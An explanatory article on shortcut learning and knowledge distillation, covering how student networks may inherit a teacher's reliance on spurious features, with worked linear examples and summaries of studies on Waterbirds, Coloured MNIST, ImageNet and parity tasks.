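# Do distilled models inherit their teacher's shortcuts, and can matching explanations prevent it?

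## What are shortcut learning and knowledge distillation?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small model that costs less to run than a large one and performs nearly as well. Shortcut learning is a common fault in which a model relies on a rule that gives the right answers on data like its training data but fails when conditions change. For example, a bird classifier may rely on the water behind the bird. A student trained to imitate that classifier may learn the shortcut from it. The student may also learn the shortcut on its own, since it usually trains on the same kind of pictures, and telling these two cases apart is much of what makes the subject difficult.

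### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the decision rules that a network might implement into nested sets. The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. Within it are the rules that classify the training examples correctly. Some of these work only on those examples, which is overfitting. Others also work on new examples from the same distribution, which is the standard test in machine learning and is made by randomly splitting one dataset into training and test parts. The innermost set contains the intended solution, which still works when the test data differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the standard test but fails when the data differ in this way.

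Their toy example is a small fully connected network that separates drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images laid out in the same way, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing once the researchers broke the link between shape and position, so it had learned position. At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars). All three give the same answer on every image in which these features go together, so they get the same score on any test made up of such images, however large. Nothing in the training images indicates that people meant the network to use shape.

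In a second example, from medicine, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its prediction. The token is a spurious feature, an input feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. The signs of disease in the lung are the intended features.

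### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

Researchers find out which rule a model follows by testing it on examples where the rules give different labels. In a conflict example, the spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as a forest behind a gull. A test set can remove the correlation, so that the spurious feature carries no information about the label, or reverse it, so that the feature is misleading most of the time. Of two datasets that recur in this literature, one removes the correlation and the other reverses it.

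In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set of 4,795 images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on images distributed like the training set, but 50% on the test set.

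Label and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 97.3% on average (with the groups weighted as in the training set) and 60.0% in its worst group. Average accuracy is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues put a much stronger penalty on large weights, the average fell to 95.7% and the worst group to 21.3%. When they stopped after a single pass over the training data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. Training that minimises the loss of the worst group, combined with the strong penalty, raised that group's accuracy to 84.6%, but this method needs to know the group of every training image. A clean teacher does not rely on the spurious feature in question, and a model trained this way comes close to being one. A shortcut-reliant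 teacher is one whose outputs depend on that feature.

In Coloured MNIST, the correlation between colour and label reverses between training and test. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, which is based on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but the researchers flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so a network that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another, and 10% of the test set. An ordinarily trained network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, while a network given the images in grey scored 73.0% at test. Relying on colour alone would give 10% at test, so the first network still made some use of the digit.

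Another common summary is the difference between accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on the changed one. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) call this the spurious gap in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, and for images they use the worst group as the changed test. Sagawa and colleagues' figures give a gap of 37.3 points for ordinary training on Waterbirds. A model can narrow the gap by getting worse on the ordinary test, so both accuracies should be reported with it.

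Worst-group accuracy can also mislead, because a group may do badly if it is small or its birds are hard to recognise, whatever the background. The flip test avoids this by keeping the example and changing only the spurious feature. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, used it on networks that assign encrypted internet traffic to one of 102 web services. Abbasi added an artificial feature with eight possible values to the training records. The feature took the value associated with the true service with probability ρ, and a random value otherwise. Abbasi measured reliance as the network's macro-F1 when the feature points to the right service minus its macro-F1 when the feature points to a wrong one. Macro-F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall and counts every class equally.

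A network with 2.3 million parameters had a reliance of 0.000 at ρ = 0, 0.037 at ρ = 0.5, 0.103 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.800 at ρ = 1. Reliance probably rises so sharply between ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 1 because the training data no longer contain any conflict examples. At ρ = 0.9 some remain, and they increase the training loss of a network that follows the feature blindly. The flip test requires a feature that one can alter without changing anything else, so it is easier to apply to planted features than to natural ones.

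### Predictivity and availability

In Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so minimising training error favours using colour. Shortcut learning is more puzzling in Waterbirds, where the bird's species determines the label and the background agrees with the label only 95% of the time, yet an ordinarily trained network still relies on the background.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains such cases by separating a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers varied the two independently by generating artificial data from a pair of hidden features and mixing both into an input of 100 numbers. The core feature indicated the class correctly in 90% of cases. The shortcut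 feature was never more predictive than that, but the researchers could make it more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on this shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones. Hermann and colleagues also prove that, among very wide two-layer networks, a linear network has no bias towards the more available feature, while a network with ReLU units, the most common nonlinearity, does. The proof relies on several approximations, so most of the evidence for networks of practical size comes from the experiments.

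In images, a feature's availability can depend on the area it covers. Researchers trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle was larger, the model tended to rely on its colour, even if that colour was less predictive than the square's. Availability also mattered in images sampled from Waterbirds, where accuracy on birds with a misleading background rose when researchers enlarged the bird, deleted patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

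Availability matters for distillation because it depends on the network as well as the data, and a student usually differs from its teacher in depth, width or architecture. A cue that the teacher did not need may be the easiest one for the student to extract, and the student may then rely on it for that reason, not because it is imitating the teacher.

### Output distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its standard form. A classifier computes one number for each class, the logit, and a function known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Distillation first divides the logits by a temperature T. If the teacher's logit for class i is vᵢ, its softened probability for that class is

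pᵢ(T) = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

A temperature of 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and higher values flatten them. These probabilities are the soft targets on which the student trains, in place of a single correct label. Take a photograph of a cow on grass for which a teacher computes the logits 8 for cow, 4 for sheep and 0 for camel:

| Class | Teacher's logit | Soft target at T = 1 | Soft target at T = 4 |
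|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 8 | 0.982 | 0.665 |
| Sheep | 4 | 0.018 | 0.245 |
| Camel | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.090 |

At T = 1 the soft targets hardly differ from the plain label "cow", but at T = 4 they clearly show how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. Hinton and colleagues think distillation is valuable because the relative probabilities of the wrong answers reflect how the teacher generalises. In their example, a model has a very small chance of mistaking a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, and a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot.

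A teacher can pass on a shortcut in the same way. If it relies partly on the meadow, it will assign "sheep" a higher probability for a cow on grass than for a cow on a beach, and the student trains on that difference. But the student can't tell from the figure of 0.245 alone whether it came from the grass or the four legs.

The student's loss compares its own softened probabilities q with the teacher's:

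L = α · T² · KL(p(T) ‖ q(T)) + (1 − α) · CE(y, q(1))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as q departs from p. CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label y, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to y at a temperature of 1. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the label term, and Abbasi set α to 0.9. The label term is optional. Without it, distillation needs no labels, and the distillation data, the inputs on which the student imitates the teacher, can differ from the teacher's training data.

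The factor T² keeps the label term from dominating training at high temperatures. Without it, the gradient of the divergence with respect to the student's logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. At high temperatures qᵢ − pᵢ also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, so the gradient falls roughly as 1/T². In the limit of very high T, if each example's logits are centred on zero, this gradient becomes (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(N·T²), where vᵢ is the teacher's logit and N is the number of classes, so the student is trained to match the teacher's logits.

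Suppose a student gets the cow right but swaps the other two animals, with logits of 8 for cow, 0 for sheep and 4 for camel. At T = 1 its divergence from the teacher is only 0.07, because the swapped probabilities are both close to zero. At T = 4 the divergence is 0.15, and the factor of 16 raises it to 2.5. A student distilled at a low temperature can therefore ignore nearly everything in the teacher's outputs except the top answer.

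Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained alone and without regularisation, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. The large network had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels, but the smaller network's training data contained no shifted digits.

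In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the distillation data. The student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly, after they raised its bias term for that class by an amount tuned on the test set. Despite this tuning, a teacher's outputs on some inputs evidently carry information about how it treats inputs that the student never receives. Hinton and colleagues welcomed this because their teacher generalised well. But if a teacher relies on a shortcut, the student might learn it even when the spurious feature is left out of the distillation data.

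Output distillation uses only the teacher's probabilities or logits. Feature distillation trains the student to match the teacher's internal activations. Explanation matching trains the student to match attribution maps, which score each part of an input by how much it contributes to an output.

### What a claim of inheritance needs

If a student of a shortcut-reliant teacher fails on conflict examples, the cause may be the teacher, distillation data that contain the same correlation, or the student's size.

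Comparing a student with its teacher shows how much of the teacher's behaviour, good or bad, remains after distillation. Cheng and colleagues make this comparison for models trained to resist shortcuts. The comparison doesn't show whether a shared shortcut came from the teacher, because two networks trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut independently.

Cheng and colleagues therefore also train the student's architecture on the same task without a teacher and compare it with the distilled student. Any difference comes from distillation, but not necessarily from this particular teacher, because soft targets regularise the student whatever their source. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct label to the others, has a similar effect without a teacher. Abbasi concludes that a claim of inheritance requires a third comparison, between copies of the same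 student distilled from different teachers, with everything else held constant.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, ran all three comparisons in one experiment on sensitivity to colour. They trained a ResNet-50 teacher on photographs with randomly altered colours and distilled it into a ResNet-18 on unaltered photographs. Then they counted how often each model gave the same answer for a photograph and a recoloured copy. The teacher did so for 92.5% of the photographs, a ResNet-18 trained alone for 71.3%, and the distilled ResNet-18 for 82.1%, about halfway between the two. When the researchers distilled from a ResNet-50 that had not trained on altered colours, the student's agreement dropped considerably, so the 11-point gain depended on the particular teacher and was not just a general benefit of soft targets.

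Exchanging the teacher has a trap of its own, which Abbasi's experiment brings out. He distilled one small student architecture from an ensemble of five networks and, separately, from a single wider network. On the validation data the two teachers were within 0.2 points of each other in macro-F1 (on a scale of 100). For each traffic record he computed a score of how familiar it looked to each model, and he correlated the students' scores with those of both teachers. Even a student trained without any teacher correlated more strongly with the ensemble (0.749) than with the wide network (0.707). Abbasi's explanation is that an ensemble averages its members, so its scores are closer to what any network would produce. A student of the ensemble would thus appear to take after its teacher even if distillation had done nothing. He subtracts this head start, with r for the correlation:

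inheritance = [r(student, own teacher) − r(student, other teacher)] − [r(untaught student, own teacher) − r(untaught student, other teacher)]

The student in the first bracket is the distilled one, and both brackets use the same pair of teachers. At T = 4 the result was +0.007 for students of the ensemble and +0.026 for students of the wide network. These effects were small, but the test set was large enough to distinguish them from zero. At T = 1 neither result was detectably different from zero. The teacher was so accurate (96%) that its soft targets at T = 1 were almost plain labels. A finding that students inherit nothing may therefore hold only at the temperature tested.

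The corresponding experiment for a shortcut uses two teachers with about the same ordinary accuracy, one that relies on the shortcut and one that doesn't. Each is distilled into a student, using the same student architecture, distillation data and temperature. The flip test is then applied to both students and to a third trained without a teacher.

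## Why can a student match its teacher's answers and use different features?

Output distillation compares student and teacher only on the distillation data. If two features always occur together in those data, a student can reproduce all the teacher's outputs while relying on a different feature. A linear model with two features can show how this happens.

### A two-feature example

Suppose a teacher outputs 2x, where x is the intended feature and equals +1 or −1. The sign of the output gives the class. The data also contain a spurious feature s, which always equals 3x. The student outputs ax + bs and learns a and b by minimising the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. At very high temperatures, the distillation loss reduces to this squared difference.

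Because s = 3x on every example, the student's output is (a + 3b)x. It matches the teacher exactly whenever a + 3b = 2. The weights (2, 0) give zero loss, but so do (0, 2/3) and (−1, 1). The solution the student reaches depends on where it starts and how gradient descent moves. The gradient of half the squared error is a + 3b − 2 with respect to a, and three times that with respect to b, so b always changes three times as fast as a. Starting from (0, 0), the student moves along the line b = 3a until it reaches (0.2, 0.6). It now matches the teacher exactly, but at x = +1 the spurious feature supplies 1.8 of the 2 units of output.

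If the spurious feature is reversed, so that x = +1 and s = −3, the teacher still outputs +2, but the student outputs 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6, which is the wrong class. The two models would still agree on every example in an ordinary test set, where s equals 3x.

The factor of 3 corresponds to availability in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues. If s = cx, the spurious feature accounts for c²/(1 + c²) of the student's output, which is 10% for c = 1/3, 50% for c = 1 and 90% for c = 3.

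*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) proves that if a linear student with any number of features starts from zero, its weights converge to the projection of the teacher's weights onto the data span, which is the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs. Every gradient step lies in the span, so the student can't learn anything outside it. In the example, the inputs (1, 3) and (−1, −3) span a single line, and the projection of (2, 0) onto that line is (0.2, 0.6). With at least as many data points as features, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly, unless the points all lie in a smaller subspace, as even a million examples with s = 3x would.

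*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to students that start from other weights. Such a student keeps the part of its starting weights that lies outside the span. A student that starts from (1, −1) ends at (1.4, 0.2), and on the example with the reversed feature it outputs +0.8, the correct class. Two students with the same teacher and the same data can therefore differ in how much they rely on the shortcut if their starting weights differ, for instance because of earlier training.

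Whether the teacher relies on the shortcut has no effect here. A shortcut-reliant teacher with weights (0, 2/3) gives the same output as the clean one on every example, so its student also ends at (0.2, 0.6). Swapping the two teachers in an experiment would show no inheritance, even though both students fail on conflict examples.

### Conflict examples and variation within a class

Adding conflict examples labelled by the teacher to the distillation data makes the student recover its teacher's weights. Suppose some inputs have x = +1 and s = −3. The clean teacher outputs +2 on them, so the student must satisfy both a + 3b = 2 and a − 3b = 2, and the only solution is (2, 0). The shortcut-reliant teacher outputs −2 on the same inputs, so the second equation becomes a − 3b = −2 and the only solution is (0, 2/3). The student therefore inherits the shortcut if its teacher relies on it, so adding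 these examples is an improvement only if the teacher is clean.

True labels have a different effect. Suppose the loss gives equal weight to the shortcut-reliant teacher's output of −2 and a correct target of +2. The student's best output on the conflict example is then 0, and its weights end at (1, 1/3), halfway between the teacher's weights and the clean ones.

The student can also recover the teacher's weights without any conflict examples if the teacher's scores vary within a class. Suppose x has magnitude 0.5 or 1.5, while s always has magnitude 3 and the same sign as x. The clean teacher then outputs 1 for some positive examples and 3 for others. The student's weights must satisfy 0.5a + 3b = 1 and 1.5a + 3b = 3, which gives (2, 0). The spurious feature is constant within the class, so it can't account for the difference between 1 and 3.

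Hard labels do not determine the student's weights, a on the intended feature and b on the other. Any weights that make 0.5a + 3b and 1.5a + 3b both positive classify every training example correctly. A student that fits labels of +1 and −1 by least squares ends with a = 0 and b = 1/3, so it ignores the intended feature.

| Distillation data | Teacher's weights | Student's weights | Student's output at x = +1, s = −3 |
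|---|---|---|---|
| s always 3x | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0.6) | −1.6 |
| s always 3x | (0, 2/3) | (0.2, 0.6) | −1.6 |
| With conflict examples | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | +2 |
| With conflict examples | (0, 2/3) | (0, 2/3) | −2 |
| x varies in size, no conflict examples | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | +2 |
| x varies in size, no conflict examples | (0, 2/3) | (0, 2/3) | −2 |
| x varies in size, hard labels only | none | (0, 1/3) | −1 |

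Variation in the teacher's logits within a class helps the student only if the probabilities still differ after the softmax. With two classes and a temperature of 1, logit differences of 1 and 3 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95, but differences of 10 and 30 both become more than 0.9999. A higher temperature can keep those two probabilities distinct.

### Rare conflict examples take long to learn

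A single conflict example is enough in principle, but in practice the student learns slowly from conflict examples that carry little weight in the loss. If 5% of the examples are conflict examples, as in the Waterbirds training set, gradient descent on the two-feature problem converges about 56 times faster along one direction of weight space than along the other. The fast direction raises both weights, mostly that of s, and the slow direction moves weight from s to x. A student that stops training early has made little of the slow change, so it relies more on s than it would after full training.

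Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) prove in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* that distillation makes this imbalance worse in linear regression. After training for time t, a model has covered a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the distance to its target along a given direction, where λ measures how strongly the data vary in that direction. The teacher's target is the solution that fits the labels. The student's target is the trained teacher, so the student covers only a share of the distance the teacher covered, and the two shares multiply. Along the fast direction, both shares are close to 1, so the student falls only slightly short of the labels' solution.

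Suppose the teacher in the example trains on correct targets of 2x, with 5% conflict examples, and stops halfway along the slow direction. Its weights are about (1.09, 0.28), and at x = +1 and s = −3 it outputs +0.25, which is still the right class. A student that trains on this teacher's outputs for equally long gets only a quarter of the way, to about (0.63, 0.42), and outputs −0.63, which is the wrong class. The student has the same architecture and data as its teacher but relies more on the shortcut, although it would come to match the teacher if it trained for longer.

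Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern when they tracked the first-layer weights of a small nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits. They also compared teachers' and students' confidence on each example in more than 20 image and text settings. In most of them, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence levels. In the image settings, it was even less confident where the teacher had low confidence, and in most of the language settings, it was even more confident where the teacher had high confidence.

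This exaggeration can be useful. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave some CIFAR-100 images (small photographs in 100 classes) wrong labels, the teacher fitted these images poorly and the student fitted them even worse. The student was 3% more accurate than its teacher, which had the same architecture. But a conflict example resembles a mislabelled one, because in both, the direction a network learns first predicts a class other than the label. The tendency that protects a student from label noise may therefore also make it neglect conflict examples. The researchers also found that distillation can reduce accuracy when the teacher has not fitted its training labels well, and they suggest that such a teacher has not converged along some important direction.

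### What the example leaves out

The linear student could represent its teacher exactly, but a small student may not have the capacity to compute the intended feature, and then conflict examples can't help it much. If the student in the example could use only s, and 5% of the data were conflict examples, its best fit to a clean teacher would be b = 0.6. On a conflict example where the teacher outputs +2, it would output −1.8.

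The example also provides the two features, whereas an image network has to learn its features from pixels. The outputs on two inputs that point in different directions determine a linear function of two features everywhere, but not a nonlinear one. A large network may memorise the few conflict examples without changing how it treats new ones.

Still, image networks can fail in the same way. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) studies students that learn only part of what their teacher can do. When the researchers planted a spurious correlation in the distillation data, students trained by simple methods fell to nearly random accuracy on the test data. SubDistill, a more elaborate method, kept its accuracy high. The correlations were artificial, which made their strength easy to control, but the study doesn't show how the methods would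 perform with natural ones.

### How often students disagree with their teachers

Students of deep networks often fail to match their teachers even on ordinary test data. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity, which is how often student and teacher give the same top answer. They trained students on the teacher's outputs, without labels. When they distilled a small handwritten-digit network into another with the same architecture, agreement exceeded 99% once there were enough distillation data. When they distilled a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 into another ResNet-56, agreement stayed below 80%, even with tens of thousands of generated images added. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, the best data augmentation method tested gave 86% agreement. Students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with the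 ensemble nearly as much, so most of that agreement came from both models being right.

Stanton and colleagues considered two explanations. One is identifiability, meaning that the distillation data don't distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one, as in the two-feature example. The other is optimisation, meaning that the student does not match the teacher even on the distillation data. They found that fresh or additional data raised test agreement only slightly. Agreement on the distillation data could also be poor, as low as 60% under the heaviest augmentation, although student and teacher had the same architecture.

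Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-20 into another ResNet-20, so the teacher's own weights were a perfect solution. After 300 passes over the data, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of the training images, and after 5,000 passes on 83%. Agreement approached 100% only when the student started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights, with the teacher's making up at least 37.5%. Starting from the same initial weights as the teacher made no difference to test agreement. They concluded that optimisation was the main obstacle to matching the teacher.

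For shortcuts, though, identifiability matters more than this conclusion suggests. In the two-feature example, optimisation succeeds completely and the student agrees with its teacher on 100% of an ordinary test, but it still gives the opposite answer to the teacher's on a conflict example. Adding more images from the same source, or flipped and cropped copies, doesn't remove a correlation between object and background. So the small benefit that Stanton and colleagues got from additional data is weak evidence of how much conflict examples would help.

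Later experiments qualified the finding in two ways. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied how much data the student receives. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, a network reached 35.4% accuracy when trained on labels and 60.8% when trained on the teacher's outputs. Label smoothing added only 0.4 points, so the gain came from the content of the teacher's outputs and not merely from their softness. Across datasets and data sizes, the students that gained most in agreement with the teacher also gained most in accuracy, though agreement never reached 100%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the teacher's probabilities with its top answers. This fits the role of graded scores in the two-feature example, although accuracy doesn't measure which features a student uses.

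Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, tested how much of the agreement comes from the teacher. They compared distilled students with networks trained on the labels alone, in a different order, and with students whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, their first ResNet-50 teacher fitted its training labels almost perfectly. Its students disagreed with it on 15.1% of test images, and networks trained on labels alone disagreed with it on 15.3%. They then trained a teacher with stronger data augmentation, which lowered its training accuracy to 84%. Its students disagreed with it on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for networks trained on labels alone.

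The first teacher's outputs were almost plain labels, like those of Abbasi's teacher at T = 1. A student may therefore fail to learn its teacher's features, good or bad, because the teacher fits the data too well.

The additional agreement was mostly on the teacher's mistakes. Compared with the better control, students of the augmented teacher agreed with it about 12 percentage points more often on images it got wrong, and the increase was much smaller on images it got right. Some asymmetry is expected, since two accurate networks already agree on most of the inputs that one of them gets right. But a shortcut-reliant teacher tends to be wrong on conflict examples, so this kind of agreement could include answers based on its shortcuts.

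Lanzillotta and colleagues got larger gains at higher temperatures, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that a higher temperature made students less like their teachers. Their different losses may explain the disagreement. Mason-Williams and colleagues kept a label term, and their loss as printed omits the factor T², so labels increasingly outweigh the teacher as the temperature rises. Lanzillotta and colleagues instead compared students trained on the teacher's outputs with students trained on labels.

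### Do student and teacher use the same mechanisms?

Agreement on ordinary test data can't answer this question, so Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, defined what a model relies on by how it responds to changes. They treat each example as the product of a set of hidden variables, such as the shape of an object and the background behind it. A model uses a set of these variables as its mechanism on an example if its output stays the same however the other variables change. In symbols, if g produces an input from the variables z, the model f uses the set I when

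f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ that agrees with z on the variables in I

The set of all variables always meets this condition, so the smallest set that meets it is the informative one. In the two-feature example, where the variables are x and s, the teacher 2x uses only x and the student with weights (0.2, 0.6) uses both. On this definition, distillation transfers knowledge when the student and teacher are unaffected by the same changes. The flip test applies the same idea to one variable and measures the size of the effect.

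#### Three cues in one image

For images, Wu and colleagues combined three cues that can each indicate the class. The intended cue is a photograph from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The second is a clothing picture from Fashion-MNIST with the same class number, joined to the photograph. The third is a small box of random pixels that replaces part of the photograph and whose position can depend on the class. A dataset can contain any one, two or all three of the cues, giving seven kinds of dataset and 49 pairings of teacher data with distillation data. The researchers tested each pairing on all seven kinds of dataset, with three random seeds, for each of three distillation losses. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18s, so the student had as much capacity as the teacher, and no loss included the true labels.

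With output distillation, students favoured the simplest cue. When the box was in both the teacher's data and the distillation data, the student learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and learned little about the photograph. The teacher had the same bias, so this result alone doesn't show whether the student copied the bias or learned it independently.

A student could learn to classify by the clothing picture, even though its teacher's training data had no such cue, if the distillation data contained both the clothing and the box. The teacher used the box to give the right answers, and the student connected those answers with the clothing. The student therefore acquired a spurious feature that it couldn't have inherited, as in the two-feature example with a clean teacher.

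The Jacobian of a network is the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to each part of the input. Jacobian matching adds a penalty on the squared difference between the student's Jacobian and the teacher's. This trains the student to match how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in the input, as well as the outputs themselves. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) showed that Jacobian matching is equivalent to distillation with noise added to the inputs. Noise that moves x and s separately would break the relation s = 3x, which suggests why the method might help.

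Jacobian matching had small effects in the image experiments. They were clearest when the teacher's data and the distillation data had few cues in common. Students became less likely to learn a cue found only in the distillation data, and they sometimes did better on a cue found only in the teacher's data. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method is useful when the teacher's data are cleaner than the student's. Jacobian matching reduced the divergence between student and teacher outputs on the test sets when the two had trained on the same kind of data, but increased it when the cues differed.

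The contrastive loss is a form of feature distillation that uses the activations in each network's second-to-last layer. An auxiliary model receives one activation from the teacher and one from the student, and is trained to detect whether both came from the same input. The student is trained jointly with it to make pairs from the same input recognisable. Of the three losses, this one gave the lowest divergence between student and teacher. It also strongly reduced the student's use of the box when the box was missing from either the teacher's data or the distillation data. When both datasets contained a simple cue, the student could still learn to use it.

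The contrastive loss lowered accuracy by around 40%. Wu and colleagues stopped all training after a fixed number of passes and think longer training might remove the drop, but they did not test this. A drop this large makes the benefit hard to judge, because a student that has learned less overall has probably also learned less of the shortcut.

#### A parity task with varying numbers of conflict examples

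The second dataset consists of strings of bits. In the hard task, control bits at the start of the string select a short substring, and the label is that substring's parity, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. The simple task is the parity of a few other bits, which becomes a shortcut when it is made to match the label. Wu and colleagues trained the teacher on data in which only the hard task predicted the label, so the teacher did not rely on the shortcut. They then varied the fraction of distillation examples in which the simple parity was made to match the label, and tested students on data in which it was random.

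Students learned the hard task at every fraction below 100%, but they needed more training steps to reach a given accuracy as the fraction rose and when there were more substrings to choose from. This held for a simple feedforward network and for a small transformer. At 100%, the student never learned the hard task, even though every target came from a clean teacher. The linear example predicts both results, because the student needs some examples that separate the two features and takes longer to learn when these are rarer.

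The feedforward network needed fewer steps with the Jacobian penalty. This was the strongest benefit of Jacobian matching in the paper, but it still depended on some distillation examples in which only the hard task predicted the label. In a linear model, matching the derivatives would determine both weights without any such examples. Jacobian matching may work less well on strings of bits, since derivatives describe small changes and a bit can only flip.

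Wu and colleagues warn that the effect of each additional loss will vary with the dataset and the kind of data, and that their results should not be taken as general. Their cues were also artificial and easy to separate. In the image experiments, the students had the same architecture as their teachers, so those experiments don't show what a smaller student would do.

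## Does a student pick up the shortcuts of a teacher that relies on them?

In the two-feature example, a student inherits its teacher's shortcut only if the distillation data separate the spurious feature from the intended one, either with examples where the two conflict or with variation within a class. Trained image networks inherit more than this example suggests. In experiments by Ojha and colleagues, students picked up teacher behaviors that the distillation data did not directly show.

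### Habits that pass through ordinary images

Most of these experiments used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ojha and colleagues compared distilled students with the same network trained on labels alone. They tried output distillation at a temperature of 4, feature distillation from a middle layer, and a contrastive loss on late activations, similar to the one Wu and colleagues used. All three methods kept the label term.

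In the colour experiment, output distillation from the colour-trained teacher raised the student's agreement between photographs and recoloured copies by 11 points. The control teacher raised it by under 3 points, so about three quarters of the gain depended on the choice of teacher. The contrastive loss raised agreement by 8 points with the colour-trained teacher and not at all with the control. Matching the middle layer had almost no effect, but matching later layers raised agreement. Training a student on artificially softened labels, with no teacher, raised agreement only slightly.

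An experiment on texture comes closer to testing shortcuts. Image networks often classify by texture, such as the pattern of an elephant's skin, where people would go by shape. Ojha and colleagues tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among the answers that match either the shape or the texture, a model's shape bias is the share that match the shape. Their ResNet-50 teacher had trained on pictures repainted in the styles of various paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the class. Its shape bias was 0.81, compared with 0.21 for a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher on ordinary photographs.

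The researchers then distilled the teacher into a ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs. With a low weight on the distillation loss, the student's shape bias rose only to 0.26. With a high weight, the student acquired both the teacher's preference for shape and its poor accuracy. Its shape bias rose to 0.50, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%.

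Students also inherited their teacher's weaknesses to adversarial images, which contain changes too small for people to notice, chosen to make a network misclassify them. Ojha and colleagues made such images using the teacher's gradients and tested students on those that fooled the teacher. Images that fooled a ResNet-50 teacher fooled a ResNet-18 trained alone 44.2% of the time and a ResNet-18 distilled from that teacher 52.0% of the time. For a VGG11 student of a VGG19 teacher (two older image networks), the rate rose from 62.3% without distillation to 69.7% with it. Images made to fool an unrelated ResNet-18 fooled the two VGG11 networks almost equally often, at 69.0% and 70.5%. So distillation mainly passed on the teacher's own weaknesses and did not make the student generally fragile. Even students that were no more accurate than the network trained alone inherited these weaknesses.

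For 5,000 test images, the researchers also computed attribution maps with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that raise the score of a given class. They counted how often the distilled student's map was closer to the teacher's than the map of a student trained alone was. All three distillation methods exceeded the 50% expected by chance, middle-layer matching by the least. Output distillation can therefore bring a student's maps closer to its teacher's even though the loss contains no term for the maps. But this count only compares the two students, so the distilled student's map could still have been far from the teacher's.

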